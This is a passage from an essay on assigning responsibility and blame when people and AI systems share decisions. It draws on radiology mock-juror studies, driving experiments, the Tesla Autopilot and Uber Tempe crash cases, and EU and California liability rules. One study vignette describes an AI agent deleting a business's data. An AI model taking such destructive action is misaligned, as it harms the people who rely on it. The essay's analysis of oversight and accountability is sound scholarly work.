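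The scheme also has no row for a person whom the AI misleads. This could not happen in the X-ray test, because the stronger network did not use the weaker one's diagnosis, but a real doctor usually sees the AI's output. In 27 of the inspector's errors, she was right until the AI disagreed with her. Under the written rules, the AI and the designer would be responsible for all 27, even though she saw each weld and made the final decision.

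To use the scheme, an organisation has to find out what its staff would have decided in cases they never saw. Qi and colleagues could simply run the stronger network on every X-ray. A hospital could give its doctors a random sample of the cases the AI decided alone, mixed in with their ordinary work so that they don't know which ones the AI got wrong.

### Why a causal share is not a share of blame

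A fault at a cheese factory in Israel shows how much the measures can differ. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes a control room where an operator gets an alert whenever one of 30 milk containers is empty, then presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor fails and reports that a full container is empty. If the operator believes the report and flushes the container, the detergent ruins the milk.

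Only about one alert in 4,000 is false. An operator who doubts an alert can leave the control room and look inside the container, but if the alert is genuine, the delay costs an average of 750 shekels. A wrong flush costs 5,040. Even when the operator thinks the container is still full, the alert has a 99.8% chance of being right. Checking would therefore cost about 748 shekels on average, and flushing about 11. The best policy is to obey every alert, so the operator's actions add nothing to the system's output and the human share is zero.

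In one of the scenarios that Douer and colleagues showed to staff, the operator flushes a container that the shift supervisor had filled half an hour earlier. The supervisor is out of the room, and 2,000 litres of milk are lost. The methods in this section score the operator very differently:

| Measure | Operator's score |
|---|---|
| Human share, for an operator who follows the best policy | 0 |
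| Degree of responsibility for the lost milk | 1 |
| Degree of blame, given the alert and an imperfect memory | about 0.002 at most |
| Degree of blame, if the operator should have asked the supervisor | close to 1 |

None of these scores is a mistake. The operator contributed nothing to the policy over hundreds of alerts, but on that morning the milk would have survived if nobody had pressed the button. Whether the operator is to blame depends mostly on whether the job included asking the supervisor. Douer and colleagues put the scenario to five employees. The control-room operator assigned the person in the scenario little responsibility, while the other four, including the shift supervisor and the chief financial officer, assigned much more. Five opinions are only anecdotal evidence, as Douer and colleagues say, but the supervisor based his judgment on duties rather than causes, saying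 that the operator could have called him back.

Legal liability also differs from causal scores. If Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment and either rock alone would have broken it, each person has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Chockler and Halpern point out that under a standard American rule, the owner could still recover the whole $100 from Suzy if Billy had no money.

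A low human share is an especially poor excuse because it doesn't show whether the person couldn't contribute or didn't bother. A radiologist who signs whatever his software produces has a share of zero, and so does a physician who has to confirm a cancer program's results without any training in pathology. The radiologist would have done better by relying on his own judgement, but the physician had no way of telling which results were wrong.

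## How observers assign blame after a shared decision goes wrong

Most people who judge an accident don't calculate how much each party contributed to it. Courts often rely on common sense to decide causation too, as *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) points out.

### How researchers measure blame

Nearly all the evidence comes from short written cases called vignettes. Participants read about a decision that ended in harm, and the researchers vary one feature at random, such as whether an AI raised an alarm. If average blame differs by more than chance would explain, that feature caused the difference. But a vignette leaves out almost everything a real investigation would uncover, and its readers have nothing at stake.

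Researchers collect judgements of blame in three main ways. One is to have participants rate each party separately on a scale, for example from 0 to 100. This lets them blame two parties fully for the same harm, but a 10-point difference doesn't correspond to any particular punishment or sum of money.

Other researchers ask participants to divide 100 points of blame, much as American juries often divide fault. Each party's share depends on who else is on the list. Someone who gives a driver 60 points and the car 40 might give them 40 and 25 if the manufacturer is also listed, without thinking any better of the driver.

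In a mock verdict, participants decide whether a defendant is liable. This task is the closest to what a court decides, but it doesn't measure degrees of blame and usually includes only one defendant. Mock jurors also don't hear opposing experts or argue with each other. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) note in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* that most malpractice claims never reach a jury, although the likely verdict affects what the parties settle for.

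When people divide fault by percentage, their answers show fairly well whom they blame most but rather poorly how much they blame each party, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 US adults whether each party in a case had caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it and could have prevented it. The participants also divided the fault among the parties. When two parties had both caused the harm but one had more of the duty and ability to prevent it, that party received at least as much fault as the other in 84% of comparisons, compared with 58% if the shares were shuffled at random. But when a participant gave identical answers about two parties, their shares were within 10 points of each other only 37% of the time, compared with 27% by chance.

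### Radiologists who overrule an AI

The best-known mock-juror experiment appeared in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2025. The psychologist Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested two invented malpractice cases on 1,334 US adults, a figure given by 2 Minute Medicine. In one case a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other a radiologist missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* reports these results for the brain bleed:

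| What the mock jurors read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist had no AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its "clear" results are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

A fifth group read that the AI had found the bleed and learned how often its alarms are false. These jurors were more sympathetic to the radiologist than those who read only that the AI had found the bleed.

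The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Compared with having no AI, she did almost 20 points worse when the AI caught the mistake and only about 6 points better when the AI made it too.

Error rates matter because a jury sees only the overruled alarms that turned out to be right. Healthy patients don't sue over ignored false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and that the AI flags 9 of those and 50 of the healthy ones. About 85% of its alarms are false, so a radiologist who overrules one is usually right. But a juror who hears about a single correct alarm could easily assume that only a careless doctor would have ignored it.

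Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as "magic" and feel more sympathy for radiologists once they learn that it makes errors. This explanation fits the case where the AI raised an alarm. It fits less well where the AI also missed the bleed, because jurors who thought the AI was perfect should already have excused a radiologist who agreed with it. Learning the error rate may simply have reminded them that some bleeds are easy to miss.

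### Reading the scan before the AI's result

The same team then tested whether the radiologist's procedure affects blame, in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (*Nature Health*, March 2026). The 282 participants read about the same brain bleed. The AI correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist found no bleeding, and a blood-thinning drug then caused irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the flag and found no bleeding either time.

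Mock jurors sided against a radiologist who read the scan once in 106 of 142 cases (74.7%), compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) for one who read it twice. The difference is about 22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 11 to 33. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the jurors as "almost 50% more likely" to side against the radiologist who read the scan once, but the relative increase is 41%.

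The experiment can't distinguish the effect of the number of readings from the effect of their timing, because the radiologist who read the scan twice was also the only one who read it before seeing the flag. A third version, with two readings after the flag, would separate the two effects.

Carey, in *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, notes that the 52.9% is close to the 56.3% in the earlier experiment for a radiologist with no AI. She also suggests that jurors penalised doctors who seemed to rubber-stamp the AI's finding. That can't be right, because the radiologist overruled the AI in both versions. More likely, jurors saw the radiologist's earlier reading as a sign of an independent opinion, or just of more effort.

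### Does the AI's support protect a doctor?

Tobia and colleagues studied a different decision, how much of a chemotherapy drug to give. An AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. US adults then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults surveyed in 2023.

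Both papers compare accepting the AI's advice with rejecting it. In the 2020 data, a doctor who accepted advice to give the standard dose scored 5.77, and one who rejected it scored 3.87. But the doctor who rejected this advice also gave an unusual dose, so the comparison mixes two reasons for blame. Sorting the averages by the dose that the patient received separates them:

| Dose given | AI had advised it, 2020 | AI had advised against it, 2020 | AI had advised it, 2023 | AI had advised against it, 2023 |
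|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Five times larger | 5.09 | 3.87 | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The AI's support for the chosen dose, whichever it was, added 1.22 points in 2020 and 0.42 points in 2023. Giving the standard dose added 0.68 points in 2020 and 0.29 in 2023. The pattern was the same in both years, but the effect of the AI's support shrank by about two thirds. Public attitudes to AI may have changed, though the later survey also worded its question slightly differently.

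Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The physicians were more lenient than US adults, but they too rated a doctor who rejected advice to use the standard dose lower (5.31) than one who accepted it (6.03).

In these experiments, as in the radiology studies, when a doctor rejects the AI's advice and the patient is harmed, the AI appears to have been right. It is therefore unclear how much observers blame the doctor for rejecting the AI's advice at all, and how much for rejecting advice that seems correct in hindsight.

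### Whether people blame the AI itself

In the medical experiments, participants could blame only the doctor. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) asked people about both a driver and an AI assistant that only gave warnings. Participants rated how far they agreed that each was responsible, from −100 to 100. According to PsyPost, the assistant worked in some versions, and a wiring fault had disabled it in others.

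After a crash, participants rated the driver 28 points less responsible if the assistant had been working, and the assistant 47 points more responsible. They still rated the driver 68 points above the assistant. When the driver avoided a crash, they gave the two about equal credit. They rated a working assistant 86 points more responsible for a good outcome than for a bad one, even though they consistently described it as a tool.

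A second study replaced the AI with advanced fog lights, whose responsibility rating did not rise when they worked. Longin and colleagues conclude that people share responsibility with AI but not with ordinary tools. There is good evidence that people hold an AI responsible in a way they don't hold fog lights, but weaker evidence that only an AI reduces the driver's responsibility. Working fog lights also lowered the driver's average rating by 17 points, and the confidence interval for that drop overlaps with the one for the 28-point drop with the AI. The effect of the fog lights was not significant in the paper's regression, but this doesn't prove that the effect of the AI was larger.

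Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, distinguished eight kinds of responsibility in bail decisions. They ran two experiments with about 200 people each, using real defendants' records from Florida. Each participant judged eight cases, half involving an AI and half a human. The AI or human advised a judge in one experiment and made the decision in the other.

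Participants held humans more responsible than AI for the task itself, agreeing more strongly that a human had the authority and skill to do it and ought to make sure it was done properly. But they rated AI and humans about equally on causing the outcome, deserving blame and owing compensation, even though an AI has no money to pay it. Blame and compensation received the lowest ratings for both.

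Participants in the first experiment rated only the adviser, even though a human judge had followed the advice. Nobody rated both the judge and the adviser, so equal blame in this study doesn't mean that a judge and an AI would share blame equally for the same decision. The results also can't show whether an AI adviser protects a judge from blame.

### When a person and a car share the driving

People usually blame the driver for a crash in an ordinary car and the manufacturer for a crash in a fully autonomous one. Awad and colleagues (2020) had almost 5,000 people read about accidents in which a human and a car shared control, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*. When only one made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both made errors, participants blamed the human more.

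Nguyen and colleagues, however, cite a 2021 study by Franklin and colleagues in which people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation tested. Whether people blame the human or the machine more seems to depend on the case and on the comparison being made.

Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg, in *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, tried to predict blame for a series of joint actions. In their simulated commute, a person and an AI have to reach the office before time runs out. The person knows which roads are closed, and the AI knows which ones are congested. Partway through, the AI asks who should drive the rest of the way, and the person decides. The model predicts the person's responsibility for a late arrival as follows:

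1. Estimate the chance of arriving on time, given what the person knew, if the person drives and if the AI drives.
2. Calculate *E*, how expected the other choice was. The model makes the probability of each choice proportional to *e* raised to the power of 8 times its chance of success.
3. Calculate *S*, the probability that the other choice would in fact have got them there on time.
4. Predict responsibility as *a* + *bE* + *cS* + *dES*, with the four weights fitted to people's ratings.

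Suppose the person believes the AI has a 70% chance of arriving on time and she has a 50% chance. Under the model, she has an 83% chance of handing over the driving to the AI. If she keeps driving and arrives late, *E* is 0.83. *S* is high if the AI's route was clear, but zero if it was blocked by an accident neither of them knew about.

The model bases the AI's responsibility on the chance that the person would have arrived on time without the AI's help and on the responsibility left over after the person's rating.

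Fifty people rated how responsible the human and the AI were for 16 failed trips. The trips formed eight pairs. The drive was identical within each pair, but traffic differed so that the other choice would have worked in only one of the two trips. People held the human about 6.5 points out of 100 more responsible when the other choice would have worked, with an interval from −0.8 to 13.8. They also held the human more responsible when the choice was a poor one given what the human knew. On average across all the trips, they held the human more responsible than the AI.

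The model's predictions for the human correlated at .83 with the average ratings, compared with .38 for a simpler rule that counted only how long the human had driven. For the AI, the simpler rule did better, correlating at .96 compared with .64 for the model. Tsirtsis and colleagues also checked which of six versions of the model best described each participant's ratings of the human. The version based only on driving time was best for 21 of the 50 participants, and the full model was best for only 3. The full model therefore predicts the average rating of the human well, but it is of little use for understanding how any one observer thinks.

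It is mildly encouraging that what would have happened had only a small effect on how participants assigned blame. They could see exactly what the driver had known, which may have limited their hindsight bias, but a jury can seldom see a scan as the radiologist did, before anyone knew about the bleed.

### Where the AI's share of blame goes

A court can't order an AI to pay damages, so any blame people assign to it has to shift to other parties. Nguyen and colleagues tested where that blame goes. Each participant judged two invented cases, such as one in which an AI agent deleted a business's data, and divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. After learning that the law can't treat an AI as at fault, participants divided the fault again among the other three.

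Just over a third of participants (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one case. Three of them started with the same division and then went different ways:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First division, all three people | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second division, person A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second division, person B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second division, person C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

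Person A moved all of the AI's share to the company. Person B divided it among the company, the user and the victim in proportion to their existing shares. Person C raised the victim's and user's combined share by more than the AI had held, which reduced the company's share. If the loss was $100,000 and the court deducted the victim's share, the victim could recover $90,000 under A's division but only $75,000 under C's.

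In 73% of the cases where the AI had been given some blame, the victim or the user was blamed more after the AI was removed from the list. That figure includes people like B, who scaled up the blame for everyone who remained. If we count only larger increases, like the one in C's answer, the figure is 27%. Even this may be a little high, because some of the changes may have been random. We can't tell how many, since there was no comparison group that answered the same question twice.

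### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist M. C. Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a pattern she saw in accidents with automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the system and the company behind it.

Awad and colleagues provide the clearest experimental support. They found that people blamed the human more than the car when both had made errors. But people blamed the car more when only the car had made an error, which counts against a strong version of the claim. In Longin and colleagues' study, the driver received most of the responsibility for a crash, but the driver was steering, so this was not obviously unfair. The working AI also lowered the driver's responsibility rating, so the driver did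 not take all of the blame. The commuters in the driving simulation had real control too, because they chose who would drive.

The results of Nguyen and colleagues partly support Elish. Some participants shifted the AI's blame onto its user, and one gave the AI 65% of the fault for the deleted data and put no separate blame on the company. But others shifted blame onto victims, who had not operated anything, and most participants shifted no more blame onto either users or victims than rescaling would produce.

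The radiology experiments are poor evidence either way. A radiologist who overrules a correct alarm could have accepted it, so she is not being blamed for something outside her control. The mock jurors also could not blame the AI's manufacturer or the hospital that bought it.

The strongest version of Elish's claim concerns people with almost no control, and hardly any of these experiments included such a person. The cheese-factory operator comes closest, but only five people judged that case. A better test would randomly vary how much control the person had. For example, one group could read about a trained pathologist who signs off on a cancer program's results, and another about a physician with no such training. Both groups could then rate how much blame the physician, the manager and the developer deserve. If the two physicians received the same blame, the result would support Elish's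 claim.

Vignettes may also understate the problem, because they tell readers what the machine did wrong. After a real accident, everyone can see who was at the controls, but the company often holds the data that would show the machine's error.

### Looking careful and deciding well

If blame depends on visible procedure and hindsight, people have a reason to protect themselves even when doing so helps no one else. The AI that flagged 59 scans was wrong about 50 of them. A radiologist who orders follow-up tests for all 59 will never face a jury for ignoring an alarm, but 50 healthy patients will have tests they didn't need. If her colleague dismisses 45 of the false alarms and one real bleed, he spares 45 people the tests, but about three quarters of jurors might side against him in a trial over the missed bleed. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both radiology studies, told Penn State that such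 incentives discourage radiologists from disagreeing with AI and lead to anxiety and extra tests for patients.

In the *Nature Health* experiment, observers judged the radiologist more favorably when there was a second reading, although the patient did no better. A hospital might also be tempted to adopt double readings to reduce its legal risk without finding out whether they catch more bleeds. The student-support experiment showed that recording one's own answer first doesn't reliably improve decisions.

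None of the mock-juror studies measured what doctors actually do, and there is some evidence that doctors adapt. In interviews for *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, radiologists in Britain's National Health Service described being slightly wary of disagreeing with software that prioritised chest X-rays. They soon became comfortable overriding it, partly because they knew the patient's history, which the software didn't have. The interviews suggest that fear of blame need not last, though they can't rule out defensive habits that the radiologists don't notice in themselves.

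Another fair reply is that procedure is evidence of care. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), the mock jurors had read that radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge ordinarily used in the circumstances. They therefore had to judge whether the radiologist had been careful, not whether she had been right. Someone who examines a scan twice has taken more care than someone who examines it once, and a careful person can still miss a bleed. On this view, the jurors who were more lenient after two readings judged the case correctly.

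This reply seems right for a genuine second reading, but it doesn't work for a two-second glance made only to put an independent opinion on record, because a procedure deserves credit in proportion to the errors it can be expected to catch. An evaluator can tell the two apart by checking how long the first reading took and how often it differs from the final one, and by planting errors to see whether the extra reading catches any.

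The reply also does little to counter hindsight bias. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone points out an abnormality on an image, even jurors can see it. It is then hard to persuade them that a trained specialist could reasonably have missed it.

A hospital that investigates a missed bleed can reduce hindsight bias by mixing the scan into the ordinary work of ten other radiologists, who see the AI's flag but not the outcome. If six of them also dismiss the flag, the original radiologist probably made an understandable mistake. If all ten find the bleed, her mistake is harder to excuse, even if she read the scan several times.

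## Assigning responsibility in advance and revising it with the evidence

An organisation that gives someone the duty to catch an AI's mistakes should first find out whether a person in that job can catch them. When a radiologist has missed a bleed, showing the scan to ten other radiologists helps the hospital judge whether she could reasonably have found it. The hospital could have asked much the same question when it wrote her job description.

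### Control and knowledge

Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap uses two conditions for responsibility, control and knowledge, that go back to Aristotle. Matthias applies them to the moment when the machine acts, but they apply equally to earlier decisions, such as buying the system, setting its alarm threshold or cutting reviewers' time for each case.

For a person who watches over an AI, three questions cover most of what an evaluator needs to know:

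- *Could this person have noticed the problem?* Planted errors give a catch rate, and a short quiz shows whether the person knows what the system can't do.
- *Did they have time to act?* Logs show how long passed between the first visible sign of trouble and the last moment when stepping in would have helped.
- *Did they have the authority to stop it?* A job description is weak evidence of this. It is better to count how often people in the job have stopped the system, and to find out what happened to them afterwards.

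Suppose a plant operator notices 80% of planted faults and is quick enough to prevent an accident in 70% of those cases. When she is quick enough, she stops the line herself half the time and otherwise phones her manager first, because he scolded her predecessor for a needless stop. She will prevent only 28% of the accidents (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5), even though none of the three figures looks alarming by itself. If her contract makes her responsible for the safe running of the line, it gives her a duty she can fulfil just over a quarter of the time.

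### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Campaigners wanted to rule out arrangements in which a soldier presses a button whenever a screen lights up. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven gave the phrase a philosophical definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted a theory by Fischer and Ravizza, in which people control an action if it comes from a decision process that is their own and that responds to reasons. Their definition has two conditions:

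- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires anyone to approve each action. A lift that stops when a child's hand is in the door may be under meaningful human control even when nobody is watching it. A weapon may lack that control even when its operator confirms every target, if the operator doesn't understand the software.

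An evaluator can test tracking by changing a fact that ought to matter and checking whether the system's behaviour changes too. For a car, this might mean putting a dummy pedestrian beside the lane instead of in it. To test tracing, the evaluator first has to name a particular person. They can then use the questions about noticing, time and authority to check whether that person had real control, and the quiz to check whether that person understood the system.

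The tracking condition is harder to apply when people's reasons conflict. A driver who presses the accelerator wants to go faster, but he also doesn't want to kill anyone, and a car that speeds up when he does this may respond to the first reason but not the second. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio proposed in 2020 that evaluators distinguish a person's momentary intentions from their longer-term plans and values. This clarifies the conflict, but someone still has to decide which reason the car should follow.

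### What the driver and the car did in Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S. He had switched on Autopilot, which kept the car in its lane and controlled its speed but required the driver to pay attention. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at the end of the road and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured. Her family and Angulo sued Tesla.

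*Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out the evidence, much of it undisputed. McGee was using Autopilot on an unlit two-lane road, although the owner's manual warned drivers to use Autopilot's steering function only on highways and limited-access roads. He had also pressed the accelerator to reach 62 mph, overriding the cruise control's 45 mph limit for such roads.

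The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not sound an alert or apply its emergency brakes. Autopilot shut itself off, with a visual alert, about 1.65 seconds before the crash.

A car at 62 mph covers about 91 feet per second. McGee admitted he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet. At that speed, he would have taken about 11 seconds to cover that distance. A driver who takes a second and a half to react and then brakes hard can stop in roughly 300 feet. So McGee could have noticed the junction, had time to stop and had full authority over the car. But once he had looked down, the visual alert gave him only about 150 feet. The car's collision warning was designed to monitor up to 525 feet ahead, so an audible alert at that distance might have given him enough time. The parties disagreed about whether his foot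 on the accelerator had disabled the emergency brakes, and one of the plaintiffs' experts never firmly concluded that they should have engaged.

The evidence is mixed on how well McGee understood the car's limits. He testified that he knew the car wouldn't stop at signs and that stopping at them was his job. He also believed that it would stop for a parked car. There is no evidence that he saw Tesla's commercial claiming that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons", though he had probably watched online videos of people driving Teslas hands-free.

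Tesla also had records of McGee misusing Autopilot. When a driver kept ignoring warnings to pay attention, Autopilot locked the driver out, which Tesla called a "strikeout". McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on the drive that ended in the crash. He could clear each one by putting the car in park and then back in drive, and Tesla did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, an expert for the plaintiffs thought a longer lockout would have prevented the crash.

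The strikeouts seem to me the best evidence against Tesla because they showed, before anyone was hurt, that the safeguard was failing to keep this driver attentive. But they can't show that a better safeguard would have saved Benavides Leon. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his phone even without Autopilot, as drivers of ordinary cars often are.

### How the jury's percentages became money

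In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant, but under Florida law the jury could still assign him a share of the fault. Each party at fault pays only for its own share. Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict*, by a law firm, gives the total damages, from which Tesla's part follows:

| | Total damages | Tesla's 33% |
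|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's family | $59 million | $19.47 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million |
| Total | $129 million | $42.57 million |

The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of $242.57 million. It did not reduce the punitive damages by McGee's share, because they were meant to punish Tesla for its own conduct. To award them, the jury had to find clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, meaning a conscious disregard for other people's safety.

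The 33% is Tesla's share of the fault, not a measure of how much its design caused the crash. If the jury was right that a better design would have prevented the crash, both the driver and the design would have a degree of responsibility of 1 under Chockler and Halpern's measure. Nguyen and colleagues found that people who judged two parties identically often gave them shares more than 10 points apart. In this case, a 10-point difference in Tesla's share would have changed the compensation by $12.9 million.

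The plaintiffs could not collect McGee's share, about $86.4 million, from Tesla. He had settled for an undisclosed sum. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, far less than it eventually lost at trial.

### The ruling of February 2026 and the appeal

Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It argued that McGee alone had caused the crash and that no car in 2019 could have prevented it. It also argued that the plaintiffs' lawyers had prejudiced the jury with evidence about other accidents, Elon Musk's predictions and Tesla's handling of the crash data.

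Judge Beth Bloom upheld the $243 million verdict against Tesla in February 2026. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that she found the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. CarComplaints.com's *Benavides v. Tesla* (2026), which criticizes the ruling, describes part of her reasoning on the warnings. She reasoned that McGee might not have known how little he should trust Autopilot, that he might have had trouble reading the manual's warnings, and that these were more like instructions than warnings.

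Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July 2026 several outside groups filed briefs on its side. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) lists three technologies that the plaintiffs said the car should have had:

- geofencing, which would have stopped McGee from using Autopilot on that road
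- a camera to check that he was watching the road
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane

The Chamber replies that none of these was standard in 2019, and that Florida law judges a product by the technology of its time. It adds that braking for objects outside the lane could cause false alarms and rear-end collisions. The point about braking is fair, but it doesn't explain why Autopilot worked on roads that its manual excluded. The Chamber also warns that companies will leave out new safety features if adding one makes them liable for not adding more.

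The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, accepts that responsibility was shared. According to CBT News, he said the case was about Tesla's "reckless and unsafe deployment of its system" rather than autonomous vehicles in general.

The punitive damages may be the most vulnerable part of the verdict. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that they have no legal basis when the driver was mainly at fault. That doesn't follow, because a company can show gross disregard for safety even if someone else was more to blame for a crash. Tesla has a stronger argument from *Tesla v. Banner*, an earlier case in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages on what Tesla describes as a materially identical record.

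The amount of punitive damages is also in dispute. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to apply a Florida cap of three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, which would cut the punitive damages to $127.7 million. A cap based on the full $129 million in compensatory damages would be $387 million, too high to reduce the award. Tesla argues that the US Constitution limits punitive damages further, to no more than the $42.57 million it owes in compensation.

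The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

### The safety driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Uber employed a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to watch the road and take over if necessary, but Vasquez kept looking down at her phone.

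The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and published its findings in 2019. The software first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing how it classified her, because its designers had not provided for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. When it detected an emergency, it waited a second before acting, a delay that Uber had built in to reduce false alarms. It alerted Vasquez 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also disabled the car's original automatic braking whenever its own software was driving.

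No one can respond to an alert in 0.2 seconds, but Vasquez's job was to watch the road without waiting for one. The investigators named her distraction as the probable cause and found that Uber's poor safety culture had contributed. Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely used its recordings to check whether they were paying attention.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, in 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. In 2019, a different prosecutor had found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The company settled with members of Herzberg's family.

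The outcomes of the two cases differ partly because a criminal court decides whether the accused committed a crime and does not divide fault among everyone involved, while the Florida jury was deciding who should pay damages and could divide them. The outcomes therefore do not show that Uber was less to blame than Tesla. Uber arguably had more control than Tesla, since it designed the software, wrote the safety driver's job description and could watch her at work, whereas McGee was Tesla's customer.

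The Tempe crash is a partial example of what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Vasquez was the only person convicted, and the people who removed the second operator faced no charges. But the term describes people who had little control, and Vasquez could probably have prevented the crash by looking up. It would have been fairer to hold her responsible for looking away and her managers responsible for relying on one unchecked person to stay alert for hours.

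### Rules that fix responsibility in advance

The European Union's AI Act assigns duties before any harm occurs. Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used for hiring, credit scoring and policing. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, interpret its output, override it and stop it. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

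Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor each system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a serious enough risk, and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

These duties do not yet apply. A 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. Some examples in earlier sections fall outside the rules because the Act's list of high-risk uses makes an exception for detecting financial fraud and does not mention ordinary coding agents.

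Article 14 sets no minimum for the share of errors that overseers must catch. A company could comply on paper by providing a stop button and a training course on over-reliance, even if its overseers miss most errors. Testing overseers with planted errors would provide much better evidence that oversight is effective.

The new Product Liability Directive (2024) deals with compensation. It covers products placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly includes software. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

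The directive also helps claimants who can't examine how the product works. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The court can make a similar presumption about a defect or a causal link if the claimant has shown that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

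Under Article 13, a third party's fault does not reduce what a manufacturer owes an injured person. On the findings in the Tesla case, the company would have owed the full $129 million and could then have tried to recover part of it from McGee, although European courts award far less for grief and pain. The directive also excludes damage to data used for professional purposes, so a business whose coding agent deletes its records would have to rely on contracts or national law.

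California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in defence that the AI caused the alleged harm autonomously. Under this law, the maker of Matthias's lift could not escape liability just by pointing out that the lift had changed its own settings. The law doesn't determine who should pay, and defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was at fault.

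| Rule | Evidence it calls for | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Tests of whether overseers can understand, override and stop the system | The developer |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Records of training and authority, monitoring results, logs | The deployer, and sometimes the developer |
| Product Liability Directive | Proof of defect, damage and causation | Mostly the manufacturer, though the injured person can prove the damage |
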